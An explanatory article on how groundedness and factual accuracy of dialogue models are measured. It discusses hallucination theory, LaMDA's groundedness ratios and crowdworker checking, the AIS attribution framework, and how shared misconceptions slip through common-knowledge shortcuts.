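# Groundedness and factual accuracy in dialogue models

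## What groundedness means and how it is counted

Groundedness measures how far a dialogue model's factual statements are supported by sources that a reader can check. A dialogue model, such as ChatGPT, is a language model (a program trained to predict text) adapted for conversation. These models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so the wording rarely shows which are false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

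Users mostly want factual accuracy, meaning that a model's statements are true. Groundedness is easier to measure because a rater can compare a statement with a document. Grounded statements are usually accurate too, but the usefulness of a groundedness score depends on the exceptions.

### Why language models produce plausible falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

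Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns patterns from a very large body of text. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model has to retain each one separately. It retains Einstein's because the date appears many times in the training text, but it is unlikely to retain a birthday that appears only once, in an obituary. It has still learned what an answer to a birthday question looks like, so it gives a date even when it hasn't retained the correct one.

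Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. They treat the model as a classifier that sorts valid statements from errors: any statement to which the model gives more than a threshold probability counts as "valid". They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every correct one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. That leaves the difficulty of telling true statements from false ones. According to a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

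A model can avoid falsehoods despite the bound. One that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, though its δ is large and it is useless. Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but this only partly happens, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model with a 10% chance of being right raises its expected score by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

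*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Nature* published in May, keeps both parts of the argument. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A search engine helps with the rest but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance when a search finds nothing useful.

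### What dialogue adds

Fact-checking usually starts from a self-contained sentence, which conversation seldom supplies. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents 22,245 conversational claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In its opening example, one speaker has family in Ireland and asks whether the other has ever been there. One possible reply, "I haven't been but want to!", contains nothing to check. Another, "I haven't been. Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?", follows small talk with a falsehood phrased as a question, and refers to Ireland only as "it".

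Even the line between fact and opinion is unclear. Gupta and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed on whether a response was checkable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49. One difficult case was the claim that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time.

*BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that 42.1% of DialFact's claims contain a pronoun. Replacing each pronoun with a name helps a search engine, but a wrong name changes the claim. Park and Zubiaga cite an experiment by Chamoun and colleagues in which such replacements raised the share of relevant documents found from 56.85% to 67.00%, while the accuracy of the final verdicts fell from 44.06% to 42.71%. Their system keeps a rewritten claim only if it is consistent with the conversation, and otherwise uses the original wording.

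A model can also repeat its earlier errors when it answers a follow-up question, because it receives the whole conversation as input at every turn, including those errors. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 950 opening questions in law, research, medicine and coding, and tested models on 500 of them, with two follow-ups to each. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. In coding, by contrast, error rates fell with each turn, apparently because the requests became narrower.

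### True, supported, cited

A claim is true if the world is as the claim describes it. It is supported if the evidence shown is enough to establish it, and cited if a reference or link accompanies it. Any of these properties can occur without the other two.

Suppose a model picks a random birthday for someone its training text never mentions. The date will be right about one time in 365, even though nothing supports it and the answer includes no link to a source.

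Suppose a reference work misprints the year of the first ascent of Everest as 1935 instead of 1953, and a model with access to that page repeats 1935. A rater with the page open would have to mark the claim as supported, even though it is false and the model did not cite the page.

Fan and colleagues report a case in which a model gave a genuine citation for a false and unsupported claim. The model claimed that SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and it cited the SimpleQA paper correctly. However, the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

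Models often cite real sources that don't support their claims. On research questions, Fan and colleagues scored separately whether each reference was correct and whether it supported the claim. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode with web search, the reference was incorrect for 6.4% of claims and support was lacking for 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. Without search, the rates of incorrect references rose to 28.1% and 38.6%, so search prevented most invented sources but did less to ensure that sources supported the claims. One cause was that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A language model did the scoring, and on a sample of about 120 claims it agreed with human annotators about support 87.9% of the time. The exact percentages may therefore be off, but scoring errors are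 unlikely to explain the gap between 6% and 52%.

### LaMDA and its three ratios

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google dialogue models of the same name, which is short for Language Models for Dialog Applications. The largest has 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and was pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. The developers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a much smaller set of purpose-made examples. Crowdworkers, who are paid per task and usually lack subject expertise, produced these examples by rating and correcting the model's responses. LaMDA can also query a search system, a calculator and a translator before it replies. The model is old now, but it is a useful reference design because the paper explains each step from a crowdworker's judgement to a trained model.

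In one sample conversation, which Thoppilan and colleagues admit they cherry-picked, LaMDA plays the part of Mount Everest. The user asks who climbed it first, and then asks, "How old was Hillary then?" LaMDA replies that he was 33, dates the climb to 1953, and links to Wikipedia's article on Edmund Hillary. The answer is true, but to check it, a rater has to work out from the previous turn what "then" refers to.

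Thoppilan and colleagues score many such responses with three ratios, all based on external claims. An external claim is a statement about the world outside the conversation that could in principle be checked, such as "Rafael Nadal is the winner of Roland Garros 2020". A response like "That's a great idea" contains no external claim.

Groundedness = responses whose external claims have the support of authoritative sources ÷ responses with external claims

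Informativeness = responses whose external claims have the support of known sources ÷ all responses

Citation accuracy is the number of responses that cite a URL divided by the number of responses that make claims about the external world. Both counts exclude well-known facts such as "horses have four legs".

An invented case shows how the first two ratios interact. Let one model answer freely and another answer timidly, with 200 responses from each.

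| | Free model | Timid model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200 | 200 |
| Responses with external claims | 120 | 40 |
| Of these, supported | 90 | 36 |
| Groundedness | 90/120 = 75% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Informativeness | 90/200 = 45% | 36/200 = 18% |

Informativeness equals groundedness multiplied by the share of responses that make an external claim, which is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 for the free model and 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for the timid one. The timid model achieves higher groundedness by making fewer external claims. Which model is preferable depends on the use. The free model gives its users 90 supported responses and 30 unsupported ones, while the timid model gives 36 supported and 4 unsupported. In a pharmacy, the free model's 30 unsupported responses might matter more than its 90 supported ones. A model that always replied "I don't know" would score zero on informativeness, and its groundedness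 would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

A program can score well on a single measure with empty replies. Thoppilan and colleagues cite GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scored 70% on sensibleness, their measure of whether a reply makes sense in context.

All three ratios count whole responses, so a reply with one claim counts as much as a reply with ten. Fan and colleagues instead count atomic claims, each of which states one proposition that a rater can check without the rest of the response. The two methods can give very different results. If ten responses each contain five claims, one of which is unsupported, then 80% of the claims are supported, but no response passes a test that requires all of its claims to be supported.

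Suppose 80 of the free model's 120 responses with external claims go beyond well-known facts, and 52 of those 80 include a URL. Citation accuracy is then 52/80, or 65%. The score would be the same if all 52 links led to irrelevant pages, because a response needs only a URL to count. The groundedness score doesn't rule this out, because raters check claims against a known source, which need not be the linked page. A response can therefore count as grounded because one page supports it, and as cited because it links to a different, irrelevant page. LaMDA's own scores, 73.2% for groundedness and 65% for citation accuracy, likewise don't show whether its links support its claims.

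### Attributable to Identified Sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), from another Google team, presents a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which ties a claim to a particular source. The system under test must supply a passage P along with its sentence s, and the sentence passes if an ordinary listener would accept the statement "According to P, s". Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that AIS is more precise than their own method.

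A sentence from a conversation may need to be paraphrased before that test can be applied. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues evaluate the answer's explicature, a paraphrase that keeps its meaning and makes sense without the conversation. Here the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 years old at the release of "Wonderwall Music". A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, although the reader must do a subtraction. The definition also fixes the time at which the sentence is interpreted, since the meaning of "died over 15 years ago" changes from year to year.

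Annotators answer two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether they can understand all the information in the response after seeing only the response and the preceding conversation. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because annotators who can see it tend to fill in gaps themselves and overlook unclear pronouns. If the answer is yes, annotators then see the source and say whether it fully supports all of that information. A single unsupported detail, misleading wording or missing context is enough to fail the whole response.

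Compared with LaMDA's definition, AIS adds a named source, an explicit treatment of context and a strict rule for partial support. It does not measure truth. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation, so the misprinted date of the Everest ascent would still count as attributable. AIS can hold only for a sentence whose explicature is declarative, and the explicature of a question is another question. The remark that places Ireland in the north Pacific is phrased as a question, so it cannot be scored.

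The scores respond to what they are meant to detect. On QReCC, a collection of conversational questions, Rashkin and colleagues compared fine-tuned models that had received the relevant passage with models that had not. About 87% of the understandable responses passed when the model had the passage, compared with 22% to 25% when it did not. Human replies can also score poorly. In Wizard of Wikipedia, where one speaker had Wikipedia articles at hand, only 15.6% of the understandable human replies passed when raters compared them with the sentence the speaker had chosen from the articles.

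Agreement among the annotators was moderate to high. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each question.

| Material | Understandable? | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| QReCC (conversational questions) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversation) | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| ToTTo (descriptions of tables) | 0.84 | 0.74 |

These figures come from favourable conditions. The nine annotators worked full time and trained on pilot rounds in which they had to justify each rating in writing, and five of them judged each example. Alpha fell to 0.54 for both questions when their ratings were compared with a consensus of two of the paper's authors on 50 QReCC examples. The authors were stricter. For example, one response named the singer John Mayer as the founder of a charity, while the source passage called the founder only "mayer". The annotators accepted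 that this was the same man, but the authors did not.

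## Which statements are checked, and the common-knowledge shortcut

The first step in checking claims against sources is to decide which statements need a source. Much of a conversation is greetings, questions, opinions and common knowledge, and looking for evidence on all of it would waste time and money. LaMDA's developers left this decision to crowdworkers, who answered three questions about each response before searching for evidence.

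### The three questions

Thoppilan and colleagues collected 4,000 conversations with about 40,000 turns, and asked the crowdworkers to steer them towards requests for information. Some crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA and corrected it as they went along, while others read records of earlier conversations turn by turn. In both cases, the crowdworker asked of each response:

1. Does it make a claim that might need an external source?
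2. Is the claim about anything other than the persona that LaMDA has improvised?
3. Does the claim go beyond simple matters of common sense?

If the answer to any of the three questions was no, the crowdworker marked the response "good" and went on to the next turn without a search.

The first question rules out "That's a great idea", the second rules out "I baked three cakes last week", and the third rules out "horses have four legs". For "He is 31 years old right now", said of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, the answer to all three questions is yes, and in Thoppilan and colleagues' example the search returns an age of 35.

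The label "good" therefore covers both responses with nothing to check, such as greetings, and responses whose claims nobody looked up, including any false statements that a crowdworker took for common sense.

People disagree even about whether a response makes a factual claim, as the weak agreement among DialFact's annotators showed. LaMDA's groundedness raters had to answer yes to this question if the response contained at least one factual claim or a URL, or if they were unsure, so that doubtful cases would be checked.

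### Claims made in character

The second question exists because LaMDA learned to talk from human conversations, in which people mention their pets and baking. No source could support the remark about the three cakes, and it does users little harm if it is invented. Thoppilan and colleagues also exempt claims about any person the public wouldn't recognise, but a claim about Julius Caesar's date of birth still needs a source.

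The exclusion works badly when a remark about the persona also contains information about the world. In one sample conversation, a user asks how long it takes to pickle a cucumber, and LaMDA replies that it ferments them "for a few days to a few hours", usually for a couple of hours. This describes the speaker's habits, but the user will probably read it as advice. In another sample, LaMDA plays a Weddell seal and says that "we" take sand baths, which leave a new waterproof layer on the fur. Weddell seals live on Antarctic sea ice, so this is a doubtful claim about a real animal, even though LaMDA makes it in character.

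When LaMDA plays Mount Everest, it gives its height as over 29,000 feet. A crowdworker who exempts only obscure people from checking would look that up, while one who exempts everything about the persona might not. The Everest character's responses needed checking, since about 30% of them contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source. A crowdworker could handle all three cases by removing the "I" or "we" from the sentence and asking whether the user would still learn something about pickles, seals or mountains.

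Exempting obscure people can let false claims about real people go unchecked. A crowdworker who has never heard of Adam Kalai could pass over an invented birthday for him, even though his birthday is a fact and a model is especially likely to get it wrong.

### Two versions of the common-knowledge test

Thoppilan and colleagues describe the third test in two ways and don't explain how the two fit together. In one, the developers ask crowdworkers whether they know a claim to be true. If three different crowdworkers all know it, the developers assume it is common knowledge and skip the search. In the other, the single crowdworker correcting the conversation decides whether the claim goes beyond common sense.

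The two tests can give different results. Three people may all know that Douglas Adams wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but few would call that common sense. The three-person test covers more subjects and better protects against one person's mistake, which is enough to let a falsehood through the one-person test.

Either version of the shortcut saves crowdworkers a lot of work. Answering yes or no takes seconds, while a search requires them to write a query, read the results, perhaps try again, rewrite the response and add a link. Automated fact-checkers have since changed how much work it takes to check a claim. Users also don't have to wait for a search or read past a link when the model says something obvious, such as that horses have legs.

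The common-knowledge shortcut also affects what the model learns. The finished LaMDA takes the conversation and its own draft as input, then produces either a search query or a reply to the user. It learns this choice from the crowdworkers' examples. Turns that went to a search teach it to search. Turns marked "good" presumably teach it to send the draft unchanged, so it comes to imitate the crowdworkers' sense of what is obvious. When a false claim passes as common knowledge, the model receives an example in which the claim was acceptable and also learns to skip the search that could have corrected it. Today's chatbots also decide when to search, so the same risk arises wherever their training rewards leaving familiar claims unchecked.

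### Why unanimity does not stop a misconception

Three people rarely make the same mistake by chance. They can easily make it if all three have heard the same false story.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 false claims, of which 950 are ordinary errors, such as a wrong date for a minor battle, and 50 are popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Suppose also that each crowdworker is wrongly sure that a given ordinary error is true with probability 0.05, and that a given misconception is true with probability 0.7. These numbers are illustrative.

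The chance that three crowdworkers all accept an ordinary falsehood is 0.05³, or 0.000125, so about 0.1 of the 950 ordinary falsehoods pass. For a misconception the chance is 0.7³, or 0.343, so about 17 of the 50 misconceptions pass. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of crowdworkers. Its last column shows how many well-known facts pass if each crowdworker recognises such a fact with probability 0.95.

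| Crowdworkers who must all "know" the claim | Ordinary falsehoods that pass (of 950) | Misconceptions that pass (of 50) | Well-known facts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 35 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 17 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 8 | 77% |
| 11 | almost 0 | 1 | 57% |

Adding crowdworkers is a poor remedy. With five, about 8 misconceptions still pass as common knowledge, and it takes eleven to reduce that to one. But with eleven, the test also requires a search for 43% of well-known facts, which defeats its purpose.

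A developer who knew only the average error rate would greatly underestimate how many falsehoods pass all three crowdworkers. A crowdworker accepts 8.25% of the 1,000 falsehoods, and cubing that rate gives about 0.6 falsehoods that pass, but in this example about 17 do. Cubing the rate is valid only if the crowdworkers' mistakes are independent. Here, the second crowdworker accepts 33% of the falsehoods that the first accepted, because many of those are misconceptions, and the third accepts 64% of the falsehoods that the first two accepted.

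### Evidence for shared errors

Psychologists have long tested general knowledge to find out which facts people know and which mistakes they make. In *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms*, Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues (2016) asked 294 students in Spain 132 questions from an American set. When asked which country uses the yen, 134 students answered Japan and 133 answered China. If a developer picked three of these students at random, there would be about a 9% chance that all three had answered China.

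Most wrong answers are less popular. Seven of the students gave "Holmes" as the surname of the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and the chance of picking three of those seven is about 1 in 120,000. The 9% figure is probably too high an estimate for the shortcut, because the students were free to guess and some who wrote "China" might not have claimed to know the answer. Still, the gap between the two questions fits the illustration's assumption that most wrong answers are each given by few people, while a few are given by a large share.

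Confidence is generally a useful guide to accuracy, but crowdworkers who exempt a claim from checking only when they feel certain may still let some misconceptions through. In *General knowledge norms*, Wertgen and Richter (2023) tested 512 people in Germany, most of them students, and asked how sure they were of each answer. Across 356 questions, average confidence rose closely with the share of correct answers (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match), but participants were also fairly confident in some of their wrong answers.

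*Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports that when people choose between two answers, their confidence follows how many others make the same choice, rather than whether it is correct. This may explain the German result, because the popular answer is usually the right one. But when the popular answer is a misconception, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Requiring certainty would therefore remove many guesses but leave the most widely shared errors.

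Repetition helps explain how people become confident in false statements. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of statements and later judge the truth of a mix of old and new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raised ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would lift an average statement to about the 64th percentile of new ones.

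The effect is modest and varied a great deal between studies. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it persisted even when participants had relevant knowledge or were rewarded for accuracy. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed participants statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions. The evidence on implausible statements is mixed. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which repetition made even highly implausible claims seem truer, whereas Ye and colleagues cite others in which it did not reliably do so for extremely implausible ones.

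Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first meet it can weaken the effect. This result favours the shortcut, because crowdworkers have to make that judgement. But they had already met popular misconceptions before the task, perhaps at school and several times since.

The model is also likely to have seen a popular misconception in its training text, because people repeat it. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model retains what its training text repeats. The model can therefore state the same false claims that crowdworkers mistake for common knowledge, so crowdworkers are less likely to catch a misconception than a random invented date.

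### Common knowledge depends on who is asked

A true claim can also be common knowledge in one place and obscure in another. Wertgen and Richter translated an American set of questions and added 57 about Germany or Europe, such as one about the letters on Hamburg number plates. Of the 33 questions that at least 90% of participants answered correctly, 20 were new. About 39% of the questions received almost no correct answers, and all of these came from the American set, which includes a question about the town in the old television series *The Andy Griffith Show*.

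Questions that were harder for Americans still tended to be harder for the German and Spanish samples. The rank correlation with American results was 0.69 for the German sample and 0.73 for the Spanish one, although Duñabeitia and colleagues had left out questions that only Americans could be expected to answer. Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults*, produced separate norms for Russia because translation alone does not remove differences in difficulty between countries.

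Common knowledge also changes over time. Duñabeitia and colleagues describe an American update of the original norms, in which students were less likely to recall the answers to 139 of 299 questions than students three decades earlier. Coane and Umanath (2021), in *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, compiled separate norms for older people. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that LaMDA's crowdworkers included too many people aged 25 to 34 to represent its users. All the data were in English. A fact that three of these crowdworkers know may be new to an older user or to one in another country, who then receives it without a source.

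Annotators' professions may also affect which claims they consider worth checking. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) describes a study in which annotators with a background in the natural sciences agreed with one another on this more than those from the humanities and medicine did.

These tests concern facts that people learn. Common sense, the subject of the one-person version, might vary less from person to person. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) used ratings that 2,046 people gave to 4,407 statements. Raters said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. Only 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. For the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% agreed, and all of those who agreed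 expected most others to agree too. Even so, three random raters would all accept it only about 70% of the time. People can therefore feel that a statement is obvious to everybody when some people disagree with it.

An earlier analysis of the same ratings gives the shortcut some support. *Commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*, a summary from CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania laboratory behind the work, reports that people agreed most on straightforward factual statements about physical reality. What they considered common sense also varied little with race or political leaning. "Horses have four legs" is the safest kind of claim, unlike claims about who wrote a famous novel or what currency a distant country uses.

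### How Wikipedia and fact-checkers exempt claims

Wikipedia's editors face a similar decision, because their policy requires everything in an article to be verifiable but does not require a citation after every sentence. *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) lists reasons for adding or omitting a citation, based on the policies of the English, French and Italian editions and the judgements of 36 editors. One of the five reasons for omitting a citation is that the sentence contains only common knowledge, such as established historical or observable facts. Another is that the article has already cited a source for the claim. This reason would suit conversations too, so a model that linked to a page on Edmund Hillary two turns ago need not do so again.

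The eight reasons for adding a citation include statistics, scientific claims, surprising or controversial claims, and claims about someone's private life. Several of these would require a source for statements that LaMDA's gate lets through. A date of birth needs a citation on Wikipedia even if the person is obscure. The claim about the Great Wall is surprising, which is partly why people repeat it, so an editor could reasonably ask for a source no matter how many colleagues had heard it.

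Experienced editors make the opposite mistake to the shortcut and ask for citations that aren't needed. Redi and colleagues removed the citations from some of Wikipedia's best articles and asked editors which sentences needed one. The editors picked out almost all of the sentences that had originally carried a citation, but also many that had not. Their F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 when perfect, was 0.98 on sentences with citations and 0.61 on sentences without. Their caution creates unnecessary work, which is less serious than the unchecked falsehoods the shortcut can leave.

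Redi and colleagues showed crowdworkers sentences that Wikipedia editors had already selected as needing citations, and asked only for the reason. They thought that deciding whether a sentence needed a citation required knowledge of Wikipedia's policies and perhaps of the subject. Three crowdworkers judged each of 166 sentences, with average agreement of 0.63, compared with 0.125 for random choices. LaMDA's crowdworkers have the harder task of deciding whether a statement needs checking, though their instructions are much simpler than Wikipedia's policies.

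Wikipedia also lets any reader who doubts an uncited sentence tag it "citation needed" after publication, and by February 2019 more than 350,000 articles carried at least one such tag. When a LaMDA crowdworker marks a turn "good", it goes into the training data, where no reader will see it and be able to flag it.

Professional fact-checkers can investigate only a small part of what politicians and the media say, so they look for claims that are check-worthy, meaning worth the effort, as well as checkable. *AFaCTA* (2024) suggests that check-worthiness could depend on whether the speaker is influential and whether the topic is controversial. Neither criterion exempts a claim because people believe it. A fact-checker would give top priority to a popular misconception in a president's speech, while three crowdworkers might accept the same sentence from LaMDA without checking it.

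People often disagree about which claims are check-worthy. *MM-Claims* (2022), a collection of social media posts, reports agreement scores between 0.47 and 0.57 for three labelling tasks, and attributes the moderate scores partly to check-worthiness being subjective. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three annotators labelled the same 100 sentences. All three seldom agreed on every feature of check-worthiness, though two of them often did. The labels also reflect what fact-checking organisations find interesting. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) defines a check-worthy claim as "an assertion about the world that is checkable". Annotators who applied that definition to political speeches found many more such claims than were marked in the existing labels, possibly because news outlets pick mainly the claims they expect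 to be false.

Some researchers avoid the disagreement by dropping worthiness as a criterion. *Towards Automated Factchecking* selects claims only by whether they can be checked. For a dialogue model, this would mean keeping LaMDA's first question and deleting the third, so the model would also have to search for common knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has.

### The case for the shortcut, and how to repair it

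The shortcut looks better once true claims are included. If we add 9,000 true claims, half of them well known, to the 1,000 falsehoods from the illustration, then with three crowdworkers about 3,860 of the well-known facts pass, along with 17 falsehoods. This assumes that none of the other true claims pass. The test then eliminates 39% of all searches, and fewer than 0.5% of the exempted claims are false, compared with 10% of all claims. A developer with a fixed budget could reasonably spend it on the remaining 61%, which contain nearly all the errors.

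The shortcut also applies mainly to the training data. When raters scored LaMDA's groundedness, they were instructed to verify every factual claim with a search tool, with no exception for common knowledge. A misconception the model had learned could therefore lower its score. But the test contained only 784 responses. If each made one claim from the mixture above, only one or two would be misconceptions that had passed as common knowledge, too few to notice in a score of 73.2%. The defence is therefore strong for the average claim but weak for misconceptions, which could reach many users if the model repeats them in every conversation on the subject.

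The developers could research a random sample of the exempted claims and publish the share that was false. In the illustration, they would have to check about 625 claims, roughly one in six, for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 17 misconceptions. Random checks are therefore better for estimating the error rate than for removing errors. To remove errors, the developers could concentrate on the kinds of claims that Wikipedia gives as reasons to add a citation, and research anything surprising, scientific or statistical even if three people say they know it.

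The choice of crowdworkers matters more than their number. If one of the three comes from a group that does not share the misconceptions, and accepts each with probability 0.05 rather than 0.7, the number that pass falls from 17 to about 1. Adding two people from the original group would only reduce it to 8. A student from Japan would probably have caught the error about the yen. This remedy works for local misconceptions but does little about those that people hold everywhere. It also requires developers to know where crowdworkers disagree, which Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine.

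Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model would not make the check independent, because the model has learned from text that contains the same misconceptions. Models are also imperfect guides to what people consider obvious. Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 models, many now old, and compared how widely people and simulated populations accepted each statement. The correlation was at most 0.43, compared with 0.60 between groups of people.

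The easiest fix is for crowdworkers to label claims exempted as common knowledge "not checked" instead of "good". The developers could then leave these claims out of the examples of acceptable answers, or return to them when a new misconception was discovered or a once familiar fact changed.

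## How crowdworkers record searches and rewrite responses

When crowdworkers decide that a claim needs checking, they look for evidence and then correct the response. Thoppilan and colleagues recorded these searches and edits because they wanted LaMDA to imitate the process. For LaMDA's other qualities, such as interestingness, crowdworkers only rated what the model wrote.

### From draft to rewritten response

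To check the earlier draft about Rafael Nadal, "He is 31 years old right now", the crowdworker types a query such as "How old is Rafael Nadal?" into a text box. The software sends the text to the calculator, the translator and the search system, and joins their outputs. The calculator can't parse the question and returns nothing, while the search system returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". For many other queries, the search system returns ranked snippets, which are short extracts from web pages, with their URLs.

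The crowdworker can run as many queries as they want before rewriting the draft about Nadal's age as "He is 35 years old right now". If the new wording draws on a web page, they add its URL at the end or link particular words to it. Here the age came directly from the search system without a URL, so the user has no page to check.

Crowdworkers made these corrections either while chatting with LaMDA (the interactive setting) or while reading an earlier conversation (the static setting). In the interactive setting, the crowdworker can ask more about a doubtful claim. The static setting reuses existing conversations, but the next line may already depend on the error. If the user in an old conversation replied "Wow, only 31!", that line no longer makes sense once the crowdworker changes the age to 35.

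In both settings, crowdworkers used the same tools as the finished model, through the same text-only interface. The model learns to produce the rewritten response from the conversation, the draft, the query and the snippet. If a crowdworker instead used an ordinary browser and took the answer from a map or the tenth paragraph of an article, the rewrite would contain a fact that the snippet lacks, and the example would train the model to state things its evidence doesn't support. But a snippet can omit a qualification that appears elsewhere on the page, and a crowdworker limited to the snippet will miss it.

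Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to one another, and found that the crowdworkers made well-supported claims more often when they could use the tools. The developers therefore decided to teach the model to look things up.

### The two sets of data

The queries and rewrites come from the same 4,000 conversations in which crowdworkers decided what to check. Thoppilan and colleagues don't report how many of the 40,000 turns led to a search.

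The developers used labels of "correct" or "incorrect" on another 1,000 conversations, with 9,000 turns, to train the model to rank its own candidate outputs. Thoppilan and colleagues describe the labels both as applying to the candidates that LaMDA generated and as recording whether a query or a rewrite was correctly executed. Both descriptions can be true, since a candidate can be either a query or a reply, but the difference affects whether a label shows where an error occurred. Suppose the query "Rafael Nadal's age" returns 35 and the rewrite gives his age as 53. Separate labels for the query and the rewrite would show that the mistake was in the rewrite, whereas a single label on the final reply would show only that the reply was wrong.

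### Training example and audit trail

A search record can serve as a training example, which pairs an input, such as the draft about Nadal, with the output the model should produce, such as the query "Rafael Nadal's age". It can also serve as an audit trail, which lets someone who wasn't present work out why a crowdworker kept or changed a claim.

A recorded query can be useful for training a model but not for auditing its claims, or the reverse. In one description of LaMDA's procedure, crowdworkers write down the queries they *would* use to investigate a claim. Such a query can teach the model how to phrase a search even if nobody ran it, but it is no evidence that anybody checked the claim. A search that found nothing is a poor example for the model to imitate, but an auditor needs a record of it to distinguish a claim without evidence from one that nobody investigated.

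Even a query that somebody ran omits most of what an auditor needs. It doesn't identify the pages the crowdworker opened or the passage they relied on. The same query may return different pages a month later, so if the record has no date, the auditor can't tell which version of the web the crowdworker searched. The auditor also can't tell from the last query whether the crowdworker stopped because they had enough evidence or because they had run out of time. One alternative is to record the whole browsing session, as OpenAI did for WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a text-based browser.

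The table gives a complete record for an invented claim about a fictional bridge. Its last column shows which entries Thoppilan and colleagues describe collecting.

| Entry | Content | Described for LaMDA? |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | "Is the Tarn Bridge in Eskley very old?" | Yes |
| Draft response | "Yes, it opened in 1874." | Yes |
| Query | "When did the Tarn Bridge in Eskley open?" | Yes |
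| Snippet | "Tarn Bridge ... work began in 1874 ... first trains crossed in May 1881 ..." | Yes |
| Page opened | Eskley council's history of the bridge | No |
| Passage relied on | "Although work began in 1874, the first trains crossed in May 1881." | No |
| Date of search | 12 March 2021 | No |
| Reason for stopping | The council owns the bridge and gives the month of opening | No |
| Rewritten response | "Fairly old. It opened in 1881." | Yes |
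| Citation | URL of the council's page | Yes |

An auditor could follow this correction from LaMDA's entries alone because the snippet includes both dates. If the snippet had ended after "work began in 1874", the auditor would need the passage to understand the change.

### Leading and neutral queries

The query in the table is neutral because it omits the year. Suppose the crowdworker had copied the year from the draft and searched for "Tarn Bridge Eskley opened 1874". Search engines tend to favour pages that contain the query's words, so the top result might be a tourist site that lists "Tarn Bridge (1874)". The crowdworker would then keep the false date and add a link to the site. The response would look well sourced, but the stored query would be the auditor's best clue to what went wrong.

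The same could happen with real claims. A search for "Rafael Nadal 31 years old" would tend to return articles from 2017 and 2018, when he was 31. Researchers have studied a similar risk in experiments where people search online to check news stories.

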